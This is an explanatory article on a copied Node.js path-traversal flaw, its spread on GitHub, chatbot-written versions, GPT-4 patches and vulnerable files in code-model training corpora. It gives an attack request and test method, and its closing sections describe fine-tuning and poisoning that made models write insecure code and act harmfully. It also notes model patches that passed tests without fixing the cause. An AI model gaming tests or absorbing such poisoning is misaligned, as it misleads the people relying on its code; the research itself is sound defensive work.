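The links between the stages are inferred from similar code and plausible dates. The researchers did not establish from version histories where each of the 1,756 projects got its code. Some developers may have made the mistake independently, since this is an obvious way to write a file server. Copying is still the most likely explanation for much of the spread, because so many people saw the popular versions.

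### Why testers thought the code was safe

Some of the people who defended the code had tried the attack and seen it fail. The researchers' explanation is that the testers' own software had disarmed it. Suppose a tester types this address into a browser:

```
http://localhost:8080/../../etc/passwd
```

Browsers resolve each `..` in an address before sending it. Nothing is above the top of a web address, so they request only `/etc/passwd`. The server adds this to its own folder, looks for `/home/myapp/etc/passwd`, doesn't find it and returns an error. The tester concludes that the server blocked the attack, although the server never received it.

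The command-line program curl, which many developers use to test web servers, also removes `../` sequences from a URL's path unless the user adds the option `--path-as-is`. That option appears in a security notice for a published file server package, GitLab's *Improper Limitation of a Pathname to a Restricted Directory ('Path Traversal')*. Attackers can use it or write their own program, so the cleanup that browsers do doesn't protect a server from them.

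Akhoundali posted a working curl command under the Gist and remarked that he was 15 years late. He and his colleagues think that a demonstration like this, or an edit to the post, could have settled the matter earlier. Nobody who posted warnings on the Gist or Stack Overflow had supplied a demonstration.

### From 40,546 projects to 1,756 working attacks

The researchers first noticed the pattern in two prominent projects and obtained a CVE for each. To find out how many other projects had it, they built a program that searches GitHub for the pattern, tests the matches and prepares fixes.

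They searched GitHub for files containing a set of words that any version of the server would need, such as `http.createServer`, `fs` and `path`. GitHub's code search returns at most 1,000 results per query, so their program collected more words from the files it had already downloaded and added them to the query one at a time. Each added word narrowed the search and gave a different set of results. The program skipped words found in nearly every file, which would barely narrow the search, and words with fewer than 100 results, which would waste queries. It collected 41,870 files from 40,546 projects.

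| Stage | Files left |
|---|---|
| Contains the search words | 41,870 |
| Semgrep warns of path traversal | 8,397 |
| Program starts and opens a network port | 4,489 |
| Attack succeeds | 1,756 |

Semgrep, the static analysis tool, followed the requested path through each file to see whether it reached a file-reading function without being checked. Filtering by its warnings removed about four fifths of the files and took around three seconds per file.

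The program then tried to start each remaining server in an isolated container. It first ran the file directly, then installed the libraries the file needed and ran it again, and finally used the project's own start command. None of these worked for 3,908 files. Some were written for very old versions of Node.js, and others needed particular settings or a login before they opened a port.

For the attack, the researchers placed a file of random text, `flag.txt`, at the top of the container's file system, outside the server's folder. Their program requested it with various combinations of `..`, some disguised by replacing the dots with codes such as `%2e`. If the random text came back, the server had leaked the file. The undisguised form worked in 1,749 of the 1,756 cases, so almost none of these servers had even a weak defence.

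The attack succeeded against 39% of the servers that started. Counting static warnings alone would therefore have given a much higher total, though some of the other 61% may have had flaws that these particular requests could not reach. A successful attack leaves little doubt that the code is vulnerable, so the count of 1,756 is more reliable than most counts of insecure code.

The count is also an underestimate. The researchers manually ran the 30 most popular projects that had failed to start and found that nine were vulnerable. The search limit hid further projects, and the count excludes forks. The most popular project alone had more than 5,200 forks.

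The severity of the flaws is less certain. The researchers report a median score of 9.1, or "critical", on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. That looks too high, because with their settings the CVSS formula gives 7.5 to a server that leaks files over the network, and 9.1 only if an attacker can also crash it. They crashed 484 of the 1,756, well under half. The score also doesn't reflect whether anybody runs the server where strangers can reach it.

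### Chatbots write the same flaw

Akhoundali and colleagues next asked chatbots to write a static file server without third-party libraries. They tested eight chatbots or chatbot settings, ten times each, under three conditions, and attacked every program the chatbots produced.

| Request | Vulnerable programs out of 80 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A file server, with no mention of security | 76 | 95% |
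| A follow-up message asking the chatbot to secure that server | 42 | 52.5% |
| A secure file server, requested from the start | 56 | 70% |

Asking for security helped, but most of the programs remained vulnerable. GPT-3.5 and the "balanced" mode of Microsoft's Copilot never produced a safe server, even when asked for security. Copilot's "precise" mode did best when asked to secure its earlier answer. Only Copilot's "creative" mode did better when asked for security at the start than when asked afterwards.

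The gap between 52.5% and 70% suggests that a follow-up request works better than an initial one, perhaps because the chatbot has a finished program to inspect. The test used only one task and ten attempts per system, so the difference could also be specific to these chatbots. The ban on libraries made the task harder than much everyday work because it ruled out ready-made file servers that include a check.

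The percentages come from older models (OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in 2022), so they are weak evidence of how often current models make this exact mistake. But related errors persist. In one task from *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), none of six newer models kept file paths inside the intended folder. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns* (2026) reports a path traversal risk in 8 of 12 model-written upload programs in Go, but only 1 of 14 in JavaScript.

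The researchers conclude that the chatbots learned the vulnerable pattern from public code. This is plausible because the pattern was common and appeared in many styles. But the experiment examined only output, and the unsafe version is also the shortest program that works, so the chatbots might have produced it without learning it from public code. Even if the flaw did come from training data, the researchers could not tell whether the GitHub projects or the forum posts and courses had more influence. This matters to anyone trying to clean up the sources, because there are thousands of copies in projects but perhaps only a dozen well-known pages.

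Akhoundali and colleagues add that chatbot users lose the discussion that surrounds code on a public site. For this snippet, that discussion included several correct warnings on the Gist, but also confident replies saying that the warnings were wrong.

### Patches written by GPT-4

The 1,756 programs used different variable names and layouts, so no single patch would fit them all. The researchers used a language model to adapt one repair to each program. They tried several chatbots on a few samples, checked the results by hand and chose GPT-4.

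Simply asking a chatbot to fix the flaw went badly. The models changed unrelated code and sometimes introduced new vulnerabilities. Some patches, for example, displayed the requested path in an error message, which can let an attacker run scripts in a visitor's browser. The researchers therefore designed the repair themselves and had GPT-4 only fit it in. In simplified form, it is one condition placed before the server opens any file:

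```js
if (uri.includes("..")) return response.end();
```

This rejects every request that contains two dots in a row, including harmless ones for files such as `notes..txt`. The researchers accepted this because the alternatives had larger drawbacks. Comparing the request with its tidied form fails on Windows because Node.js turns forward slashes into backslashes there, which would make every request look suspicious. Checking that the final path lies inside the public folder is more exact, but the patching program would have to work out which folder each project meant to make public.

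The folder check is also easy to get slightly wrong. The current version of the Mozilla document, MDN's *Node.js server without a framework*, tests whether the final path starts with the public folder's path. If that folder is `/app/static`, then `/app/static-private/keys.txt` also passes. Adding a slash to the end of the folder's path prevents this. Ecosyste.ms' *node-static and @nubosoftware/node-static vulnerable to Directory Traversal* describes a vulnerability in another Node.js file server that also involved a faulty `startsWith()` check.

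GPT-4 often gave the wrong line numbers for its changes until the researchers numbered the lines in the prompt. Their program then put each patch through four checks:

- The server still starts in the same way as before.
- An ordinary request for the home page returns the same status code.
- None of the attacks can read the file outside the folder.
- CodeQL finds more `includes` checks on the requested path than there were before the patch.

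If a patch failed, the program prompted GPT-4 again, up to 20 times. Most projects needed two attempts, and the typical patch added five lines. This produced 1,600 valid patches. For another 188 programs, the tests could not show that the software still worked after the patch. The two figures add up to 32 more than the 1,756 vulnerable programs, and the researchers do not explain why.

The security checks are stronger than the functional ones. A patch that broke image delivery but not the home page would pass all four checks. The patches are small, so such damage is unlikely. The researchers also read the 40 patches that removed existing lines and found that nearly all of the removed code had only moved or changed form. They still advise maintainers to review each patch before using it.

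This success depended on a narrow, known flaw and a repair that people had designed. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, 2026) tested two much newer models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8, on six complicated vulnerabilities. The models rarely produced a complete repair without side effects, and some of their patches passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause.

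### Most maintainers did not respond

The researchers produced and tested patches for around 1,600 of the projects on their own copies. A public project changes only when its maintainer accepts the patch, and 63 projects had done so by the time the researchers published their results. Leiden University's *Vulnerability in open-source code has been floating around for 15 years* (2025) is therefore misleading when it says that around 1,600 "have already been patched".

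Public vulnerability reports also inform attackers, so for projects with fewer than 200 stars, the researchers first opened public issues that gave no details and asked the maintainers for a private way to talk. They opened 245 of these issues, and 70 projects reacted. They later sent the patch in pull requests, which are public proposals to change a project's code. They wrote privately to the most popular projects, because a leak there could have endangered many users.

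| How the maintainer received the full report | Reports | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private message, very popular projects | 31 | 13 | 41.9% |
| Public pull request | 433 | 50 | 11.5% |
| Total | 464 | 63 | 13.6% |

Of the 50 projects fixed after a pull request, 46 accepted the patch and four wrote their own. The higher rate for private messages doesn't show that privacy itself helped, because those projects were also more popular, probably had more active maintainers, and heard from the researchers individually. Jallow and colleagues, who also wrote to popular and active projects, got an even better response.

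Maintainers rejected only 24 of the 433 pull requests and left about 360 undecided. Some who replied said that the server was only for development or testing, that the project was no longer maintained, or that their software did not use the faulty part. The researchers correctly answer that attackers can also target a test server over a network while it is running, but a maintainer with little time may reasonably give such a flaw low priority.

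Two maintainers took the report for spam. The researchers slowed down partly because hundreds of similar messages from one account look like spam. Maintainers also have reason to distrust reports from strangers. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, has presented an AI-written vulnerability report in which the faulty function, the crash and the debugging session were all invented. Genuine reports are also increasing. According to Leiden University's *Measuring Github popularity as new tool in the box against cyber attacks* (2026), people reported more than 82,000 software vulnerabilities in the first ten months of 2026, over twice as many as in the same period of 2025.

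A survey of the maintainers drew 15 responses, most of them favourable to the reports. Maintainers who ignored a report were unlikely to answer a survey about it, so the responses don't show why they ignored it.

The 63 fixes amount to less than 4% of the vulnerable programs found. Nearly 1,300 projects never received a full report, mostly because they had few stars or no recent activity. Forks of a fixed project get the fix only if their owners update them. At this rate, asking maintainers one by one will not remove a common pattern from public code, even when each request includes a tested patch.

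Correcting the pages that people copy from takes far less work and protects future readers. One of the four maintainers who wrote their own fix ran a web development course at a leading American university and added the correction to the newer course material. It may prevent more copies there than it would in an ordinary project. But these corrections don't fix existing copies. The scan found the 1,756 vulnerable programs even though the Mozilla document had been fixed in 2022. The researchers posted explanations on the Gist and under both Stack Overflow questions, but the code at the top of the Gist still has no check.

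The maintainers' reasons for not fixing the code concern the danger to people who run it. An abandoned project endangers few users, but its files stay public and can end up in a training corpus. Whoever builds the corpus can leave those files out, or repair the copies before training, without the maintainer's consent.

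## What the training corpora contain

Anyone can inspect The Stack v2, the corpus that BigCode built to train its StarCoder2 code models, and Jahanshahi and Mockus examined it file by file. BigCode is an open research collaboration led by the companies ServiceNow and Hugging Face. It filtered files by licence, format and similarity to other files, but had no filter for insecure code. The most heavily cleaned version still contains old versions of about 20,000 files, roughly one in 4,400, that someone has since changed to fix a publicly known vulnerability. Outsiders know much less about the corpora behind the leading commercial models.

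### How BigCode assembled The Stack v2

*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a training corpus built from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public source code, as it stood in September 2023. From each GitHub repository, the corpus took only the main branch, in the latest version that the archive held. A project therefore contributed only the flaws it had not repaired by its last crawl.

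The corpus includes files with a permissive licence, which allows almost any reuse, and files with no licence. It excludes commercial code and copyleft code, whose licence requires programs built from it to carry the same licence. Further filters removed oversized files, files with very long lines, files with few letters and files whose first lines state that a tool generated them. The last steps removed near-duplicates, malware and the code of developers who had asked to be left out.

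The training set for the largest StarCoder2 model has 913 billion tokens, about 85% of them from repository files. The rest includes pull requests, documentation, computational notebooks and about 10 billion tokens from Stack Overflow, or 1.1% of the total.

Lozhkov and colleagues took the forum text from a September 2023 copy of the site and dropped questions with fewer than three answers. Errors in the copy had paired some answers with the wrong questions. To find these, they had the language model Llama 2 rate 20,000 pairs, trained a small classifier on the ratings, and removed threads that scored badly. Because the classifier only estimates whether an answer belongs to its question, insecure answers can still pass.

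Each remaining thread became one training text, with the question first and then the answers in random order. Each answer includes its vote score and, if the asker accepted it, a note saying so. Fischer and colleagues found that these scores barely distinguish secure answers from insecure ones. The format leaves out the comments below an answer, where readers usually post security warnings, so a model is trained on the insecure code and its score without the warnings.

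### What the filters can remove

| Step | What it removes | Effect on insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Licence filter | Copyleft and commercial code | Removes some by accident |
| Format filters | Oversized, tool-generated or mostly non-text files | Very little, since a vulnerable line looks like any other |
| Near-duplicate removal | All but one of each group of similar files | Reduces repetition, but may keep the faulty version |
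| Malware scan | 59,442 files, or 0.009% of those scanned | Catches programs written to do harm, not honest mistakes |
| Redaction of personal data | Names, email addresses, passwords and access keys | Hides the secret, but leaves the habit of writing it into the code |

Some filtering choices also favour outdated library versions. Lozhkov and colleagues discarded most plain-text files but kept those with "requirement" in the name, where Python projects list the libraries they need. These lists may name vulnerable versions. They also removed pull requests that were opened by bots or had words such as "dependency" or "release" in the title. This is a reasonable way to avoid monotonous text, but it also removes many examples of projects moving from a vulnerable library version to a safe one. The remaining pull requests show code before and after a change, so they may include some security repairs.

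### How the audit works

Jahanshahi and Mockus looked up each file's hash in World of Code, which held more than 26 billion file versions at the time. They counted a file as having a newer version if a commit, or recorded change, had replaced that exact version in any public project. They labeled the old version buggy if the commit's message contained words such as "fix", "bug" or "error", and vulnerable if it contained a CVE number.

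The method's main advantage is that a fix in one project exposes unfixed copies everywhere else. If a student copied a library file in 2016 and the library's maintainers fixed it in 2018, the method flags the student's copy even though nobody has edited it since.

Jahanshahi and Mockus applied the method to two lists of files, called "full" and "smol". The full list is almost certainly the filtered set for the largest StarCoder2 model rather than the whole dataset. It has 583 million file versions, while the whole dataset has more than three billion files and its deduplicated version has 784 million in 32 popular languages alone. The smol list has 87 million file versions in 17 programming languages and some documentation formats. It should be a subset of the full list, but only 26% of it overlapped with that list.

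| Finding | Full | Smol | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a newer version | 17.3% | 10.2% | All file versions |
| Never modified since its creation | 58.4% | 52.8% | All file versions |
| A bug fix replaced it | 17.3% | 14.4% | File versions with a newer version |
| The fix cites a CVE | 2.4% | 1.9% | File versions that a bug fix replaced |

The two 17.3% figures have different denominators and match only by coincidence. Multiplying them gives an estimate that about 3% of the file versions in the full list have a known bug fix. In smol, the share is about 1.5%.

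These percentages come from samples, and the bug-fix sample overrepresents widely copied files. Jahanshahi and Mockus drew one in every 128 commits and suggest multiplying the counts by 128 to estimate totals. For the full list, this would give 649 million replaced file versions, more than the list contains. The estimate is too high because many projects can each replace the same old file, which gives that file more chances to appear in the sample. The percentages of bug fixes and CVEs therefore describe widely copied files better than typical ones.

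For smol, they also searched for CVE numbers in the complete data, which avoids the problem. They found 11,907 commits that cited 6,947 different CVEs and replaced 19,944 file versions in the corpus. Extrapolating from the sample would have given about 97,000 file versions.

### What commit messages miss

A commit message that contains "fix" may describe a spelling correction rather than a bug fix. Jahanshahi and Mockus checked 20 commits and found that three were not clearly bug fixes. Because the sample is so small, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

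A CVE number is more specific, but one commit can replace many files. In the full list's sample, commits that cited a CVE replaced an average of 25 corpus files each. Many of these commits probably updated a whole library, in which most of the replaced files never had the flaw. The average in smol is below two, so the count of 19,944 should be less affected by this problem.

A newer version of a file is not always better. When someone copies a file and adapts it for their own project, World of Code records a newer version even if the original was fine.

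The omissions are probably much larger. Developers often fix a flaw without mentioning a CVE, and most small projects never receive one. The audit also can't flag a flaw that nobody has repaired, so it misses any flaws in the 58% of files in the full list that nobody modified, which Jahanshahi and Mockus suspect are little used and poorly tested. It would miss most of the 1,756 vulnerable file servers that Akhoundali and colleagues found for the same reason.

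Exact hashes also miss edited copies. If a developer renames one variable in a vulnerable file, its hash no longer matches that of the version a later commit repaired. Jahanshahi, Reid and Mockus (2024) acknowledge in *Beyond Dependencies* that counting only identical files probably understates how much code people copy.

The count of 6,947 CVEs is good evidence that the filters let known vulnerabilities through, but it is neither a total for the corpus nor a list of confirmed flaws. It is of little use for judging common mistakes such as SQL injection in small projects, which static analysis is better at finding.

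### Orphan vulnerabilities

The corpus has many old files even though BigCode took only the latest version of each repository. Some repositories may have changed after their last crawl, but many of the old files are more likely copies whose owners never adopted the update. The median date of the commits that replaced these files was June 2020, more than three years before the September 2023 snapshot.

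*The Extent of Orphan Vulnerabilities from Code Reuse in Open Source Software* (Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2022) defines an orphan vulnerability as a flaw that remains in copied code after someone has fixed it in another project. The researchers traced four flaws in widely copied libraries, including OpenSSL, which encrypts internet connections. Dependabot, which checks only declared libraries, reported none of them in thousands of affected projects that were not forks of the originals.

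PointCloudLibrary, a project for processing three-dimensional scans, contained code copied from the compression library zlib and went without the fix for CVE-2016-9840 for nearly nine years, according to He, Mockus and colleagues (2026) in *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source*.

Reid, Rahkema and Walden (2023) took 3,615 vulnerabilities that maintainers had fixed by changing a single file, and searched World of Code for earlier versions of those files. Other projects had copied 3,014 of the files, producing about three million copies in 719,131 projects. Those projects had replaced 3.3% of the copies with a fixed version, changed 2.3% in some other way, and left the remaining 94.4% unchanged.

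Some of the three million copies were probably harmless. Reid, Rahkema and Walden did not know when each flaw had first appeared, so they counted every version before the fix as vulnerable. One file from Fat Free CRM, a customer-management program, accounts for 87,808 copies, and its earliest versions may have been standard template code that many projects share. Most of the affected projects were tiny. The median project had seven commits, and 83% of those on GitHub had no stars.

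He, Mockus and colleagues found signs of repair much more often. They identified 17,314 commits that had copied a vulnerable file, 88% of them as part of a bundled library. Between 47% and 84% of these cases show signs of later repair. The lower figure includes only cases where the exact fixed file appears in the project, while the upper one includes any edit that replaced the vulnerable version. They caution against treating this range as a repair rate. They also counted commits rather than files and used stricter rules to remove duplicates, so the two studies are hard to compare.

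Even on the more hopeful figures, a corpus builder has plenty of time to collect a flaw after the original is fixed. In the cases where He, Mockus and colleagues could see both the original fix and a later change to the copy, the median delay between them was 640 days. Only 4.3% of the 690,500 copying events in their wider sample recorded where the file came from, and 2.0% recorded which version it was, so a corpus builder usually can't tell from the project itself that a file is an old copy.

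### Why deduplication may keep the old copy

A security fix often changes only a few lines, so the old and new versions of a file count as near-duplicates. BigCode's software grouped two files if at least 70% of the runs of five consecutive tokens found in either file appeared in both.

Suppose a file of 1,000 tokens contains 996 different runs of five consecutive tokens. A fix that changes one token alters five of them, so the two versions share 991 of 1,001 distinct runs, a similarity of 0.99. Deduplication with a threshold of 0.7 would therefore remove one version. It would take 36 such changes, scattered through the file, to bring the similarity below that threshold.

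Of two near-duplicate files, Lozhkov and colleagues kept the one whose repository had more stars and forks, and used the latest commit date to break ties. If a library with 800 stars has the fixed file and an application with 20,000 stars bundles the old one, this rule keeps the old one. The commit date is little help, because an active project can contain a file that nobody has updated for years.

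The licence filter can have a similar effect. It removes a copyleft library's own repository, but an old copy may remain in a project that has no licence file. The corpus recorded about 2.9 million file versions in the full list as permissive or unlicensed, but Jahanshahi and Mockus traced them to projects with restrictive licences.

Deduplication probably does more good than harm. Most orphan copies are in projects without stars, so deduplication will usually keep a popular original instead. It also reduces thousands of identical copies to one, which matters because models memorise repeated text more readily. But neither Lozhkov and colleagues nor Jahanshahi and Mockus measured how often it keeps the old version. Jahanshahi and Mockus credit deduplication for the lower share of outdated files in smol, yet the full list appears to come from the same deduplicated data. Smol's narrower choice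 of languages could also explain the difference.

The successor corpus, Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* (2026), uses a slightly different rule. It also puts stars and forks first, then prefers a permissive licence and finally the repository created earliest. This makes it more likely to keep an original than a copy, but it still doesn't compare versions, and the oldest repository may be abandoned.

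### What the leading laboratories disclose

Lozhkov and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI and Google had not disclosed how they developed GPT-4 and Gemini. The developers of Code Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek-Coder had released their models' weights but not their training data. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, reports that the major developers still keep the origins of their data secret for commercial reasons.

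Without a list of files, outsiders can't repeat the hash audit on a commercial corpus. They don't know how old its repository snapshots are, which copy of a duplicated file its builders kept, or whether they screened for vulnerabilities. A company may have removed far more insecure code than BigCode did, or may have added private code of unknown quality. The findings for The Stack v2 show what public repositories supply and what ordinary cleaning leaves behind, but not what share of the files in a commercial corpus are vulnerable.

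Forum data is a partial exception because some of the agreements are public. Stack Overflow announced in 2024 that Google and then OpenAI would get access to its content through a paid service. But knowing that an agreement exists isn't enough to tell which posts a company trains on, or whether it keeps the comments and corrections that StarCoder2's training format left out.

### Newer corpora and AI-written code

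Programmers ask far fewer questions on Stack Overflow than they did before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The old answers remain online, so the forum's content is ageing, and fewer visitors are there to notice when an answer becomes obsolete. The Stack v3 has no separate forum text, but code from the forum can still enter it through projects that copied it.

The new corpus has about 4.9 trillion tokens in its training set, compared with roughly 550 billion for version 2. Hugging Face took one snapshot of each repository, without its history, in a crawl that ended in August 2025. The cleaning steps are mostly the same as before, and none screens for vulnerabilities. Bundled library files are labeled but stay in the training set, although He, Mockus and colleagues found most of the copied CVEs in such files.

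The crawl also covers nearly two more years in which programmers were using AI assistants. The corpus has no label for code that a language model wrote. Its label for generated files is meant for the output of conventional tools. The filter looks for phrases such as "automatically generated" near the top of a file, and someone who pastes in a chatbot's answer has no reason to add such a phrase.

The best direct evidence on the security of AI-written code comes from projects whose developers said they had used an assistant. In *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023), Fu and colleagues collected snippets from such projects and ran static analysis tools on them. The tools reported weaknesses in roughly three in ten of the Python snippets and a quarter of the JavaScript ones. These are warnings rather than successful attacks, and developers who credit an assistant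 may not be typical. The study also covered early assistants and didn't compare their code with human code for the same tasks, so it doesn't show whether AI-written code is making the corpora less secure.

If a new model learns from an older model's output, the code's history becomes harder to trace. Hohensinner and colleagues warn that training on generated data adds a second layer of unknown sources, since the first model's training data is often secret. Version histories offer little help with recent AI-written code. A model rarely reproduces a whole file exactly, so there may be no earlier version to match, and if a file was written shortly before the crawl, people have had little time to find and fix its flaws.

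## Whether insecure output comes from the training data

Training data can cause a model to write insecure code. Models fine-tuned on insecure examples write more of it, about eleven times as much in one test. It is much less clear how often training data explains the insecure code that ordinary commercial models write. Their developers do not disclose the training data, and a vague request or missing context can lead to the same mistakes.

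### How frequency and context set the odds

The frequencies a model learns from its corpus can differ between contexts. The invented counts below describe a corpus with 1,000 customer lookups, some of which insert the visitor's text into the SQL command while others pass it separately.

| Where the lookup appears | Insecure | Safe | Share insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short scripts | 540 | 60 | 90% |
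| Large applications | 160 | 240 | 40% |
| Whole corpus | 700 | 300 | 70% |

A model that couldn't tell these settings apart would do best to give the insecure form a probability of 70%. A model that can tell them apart does better with 90% in a short script and 40% in a large application, because for any context c the best estimate is

P(insecure | c) = insecure lookups in c / all lookups in c.

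A user whose file looks like a beginner's exercise will therefore get insecure code more often than the corpus average suggests.

Now suppose someone deletes half of the 540 insecure lookups in short scripts. That leaves 270 insecure and 60 safe ones, so the insecure share there falls only from 90% to 82%. To bring it to 50%, they would have to delete 480.

The effect on output also depends on how the software picks tokens. If it picks at random according to the probabilities, about 82% of new lookups in short scripts will be insecure. If it always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), all of them will be insecure, both before and after the deletion. A change in the data can therefore change a model's probabilities without changing the code it writes.

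### Memorised text, common patterns and missing checks

In verbatim memorisation, a model reproduces a passage too long or too unusual to have arisen independently. This seems to be fairly rare in everyday use. *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (Asare, Nagappan and Asokan, 2022) cites research by GitHub in which Copilot copied passages of more than 150 characters about 1% of the time. If a defect comes from memorised text, removing the source and its copies from the training data should remove the defect.

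Code that imitates a common pattern is harder to trace to the training data. A model might build an insecure SQL command for a table of hospital appointments, using column names that appear in no training file. It has learned from thousands of programs to build commands by joining strings, and deleting any one of those programs would make almost no difference. Gurioli and colleagues left such loosely similar code out of their search tests because it may generalise over many sources, so there is no single correct file to find.

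Memorisation is hard to distinguish from imitation in short pieces of code. Asare and colleagues report that Ciniselli and colleagues trained their own model so that they could search its training data. About 10% of the model's short predictions were exact copies of training code, and about 80% were copies with different names or types. Longer predictions were less likely to match. A one-line insecure idiom will usually match something in a large corpus, so such a short match is weak evidence of where the model learned it.

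A model can also write insecure code by leaving out a safeguard. In one of Asare and colleagues' examples, the secure version of a C function adds an input check between two existing lines. Copilot left out the check and wrote the second line directly after the first. That second line appears in both the vulnerable and the repaired file, so a text match could not show which file Copilot had learned from, and it might never have seen the vulnerable one.

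### Whether models repeat real mistakes

Asare and colleagues tested whether Copilot makes the same mistakes that programmers made. They started from a public dataset of C and C++ vulnerabilities and chose 153 that programmers had fixed by changing a single block of code. For each one, they cut the file off just before the vulnerable lines, accepted Copilot's first suggestion, and compared it with the original code and the later fix. Three graduate students reviewed the suggestions that matched neither exactly and assigned 24 of them to one version or the other.

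Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues ran a similar but much larger test in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (2023). They used 16,899 mistakes from Java projects, each fixed by changing one statement. Most of these are ordinary bugs, such as a wrong variable name, rather than security flaws. They mainly tested Codex, the model Copilot was based on.

| Test | Repeated the mistake | Wrote the fix | Neither |
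|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, 153 C and C++ vulnerabilities | 33.3% | 25.5% | 41.2% |
| Codex, 16,899 Java bugs | 26.3% | 13.4% | 60.2% |
| Codex, same bugs with a comment added | 31.5% | 30.5% | 38.0% |

The Copilot result is weak evidence that the model is more likely to write vulnerable code than fixed code. Copilot repeated 51 vulnerabilities and wrote 39 fixes. If both were equally likely, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in four. Asare and colleagues found no definitive evidence of memorisation or of a strong tendency either way. A review by He and colleagues cites the study but mentions only that Copilot reproduced vulnerable patterns more often than fixed ones.

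The type of flaw made more difference. In cases of missing input validation (CWE-20), every Copilot suggestion that matched one of the two versions matched the vulnerable one. Copilot did better on integer overflows and null pointers, although the numbers for each type are small. It also wrote the fix more often for recently published vulnerabilities, in 40.6% of cases from 2019 against 15.7% from 2017. The opposite would be expected if Copilot simply repeated the version most common in its training data, because the older fixes had been public for longer.

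About 43% of Copilot's suggestions matched one of the two versions exactly. Asare and colleagues argue that memorisation can't fully explain so many matches, because GitHub's figure for copying is about 1%. But that figure covers Copilot's suggestions in general, while this test gave it the opening of real files from public projects, which is when a model is most likely to reproduce a file it has memorised.

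The Codex result is clearer, with almost two bugs for every fix. Codex is unlikely to have simply memorised the bugs from the projects' current code, because programmers had fixed them all by February 2019 and OpenAI collected the training data in 2020 or later. The training data may have included old versions from other people's copies, as The Stack v2 did, or Codex may have produced the same mistakes from more general patterns.

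Jesse and colleagues also found that programmers had taken longer to fix the bugs that Codex repeated than the bugs it avoided, with a median of 265 recorded changes to the project before the fix, against 106. This fits both explanations. A bug that lasts longer has more time to spread into copies, but it may also last longer because it looks natural to both people and models. Codex gave the bugs and their fixes similar probabilities, so it did not treat the bugs as unusual code.

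Both tests used only places where a programmer had already made a mistake, so the mistakes were easy to make, and the results don't show how often models make mistakes in ordinary work. The finding that Copilot is "not as bad" as human developers is also less impressive than it sounds, because the humans in this comparison had failed every time.

### ChatGPT and Stack Overflow on the same questions

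If models mostly repeated forum answers, their code should have the same flaws as the answers. Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024), in *Just another copy and paste?*, tested this with security-related Java questions from Stack Overflow. They gave each question to GPT-3.5 and used CodeQL to check both its code and the forum's code. CodeQL could check only code that compiled, which left 108 pairs of snippets.

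| CodeQL finding | ChatGPT | Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|
| Snippets with at least one weakness | 87 | 83 |
| Weaknesses in total | 248 | 302 |
| Weak encryption or hashing | 95 | 122 |
| Passwords or keys written into the code | 36 | 20 |
| Random number generator used incorrectly | 0 | 16 |
| Loop that never ends | 8 | 0 |

ChatGPT's code had 18% fewer weaknesses in total, although about as many of its snippets had at least one. The two sources also tended to fail on the same questions. When at least one snippet in a pair had a weakness, both did 79% of the time. That is only moderately higher than the roughly 65% expected by chance, given that about four fifths of the snippets from each source had a weakness.

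The specific weaknesses matched much less often. Hamer and colleagues counted each type of weakness once per snippet and found that only 25% of the weaknesses appeared in both the forum's snippet and ChatGPT's. ChatGPT was therefore not just repeating the forum's answer to each question. It could still have learned these weaknesses from other public code, and the most common types were the same in both sets of snippets.

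Some of the shared weaknesses may have come from the questions. Hamer and colleagues gave ChatGPT the full text of each post, and people often include their own faulty code when they ask for help. *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption* reports a test on 100 encryption posts that each contained at least one security violation. GPT-3.5 repeated almost every violation from the questions in its answers. An answer can therefore resemble forum code because the prompt contained that code.

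### Training a model on insecure code

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) describes a 2025 experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on conversations where the assistant supplies code with security vulnerabilities. The models then wrote insecure code, and also gave toxic and harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The effects were strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

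This wider change did not occur when the researchers fine-tuned the model on secure code, or when they used the same insecure answers but changed the requests to say that the code was for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching or testing a security scanner. The effect on the model's general behaviour therefore depended on both the code and the reason given for writing it.

Giordani looked for the difference inside the Qwen model by calculating each training example's gradient, the direction in which that example would move the model's weights. Although the answers in the two sets were identical, examples from different sets often pushed the weights in unrelated or opposite directions. If the same holds in pretraining, a vulnerable snippet with a warning beside it could have a different effect from the same snippet without one. StarCoder2's training format removed the forum comments where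 most such warnings appear.

Giordani also disputes that the harmful behaviour was new. He took a violent answer from Betley and colleagues' paper and compared the probabilities that three versions of Qwen gave it. The version with ordinary instruction training gave it a low probability, while the pretrained version and the one fine-tuned on insecure code both gave it a much higher one. Giordani concludes that the fine-tuning weakened earlier safety training and let old behaviour return, though he does not regard his analysis as definitive proof. Similarly, the model may have been able to write insecure code since pretraining, in which case fine-tuning made it more likely to do so rather than teaching it something new.

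In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on vulnerable code from real projects. They used CodeQL to find it in 6 million files from The Stack, the predecessor of The Stack v2. The table shows how often the models' completions had each weakness before and after this training.

| Weakness | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation (CWE-20) | 3.4% | 38.2% |
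| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 3.5% | 14.2% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 0.5% | 2.3% |

Tran and colleagues conclude that training on public vulnerable code does not significantly raise the rate for some dangerous weaknesses. They name SQL injection, command injection and cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run scripts in another visitor's browser. But they report a rate after fine-tuning only for cross-site scripting. They could not test command injection because they found too few examples. Two of the three rates they measured rose sharply, so the experiment supports carryover more than their conclusion suggests.

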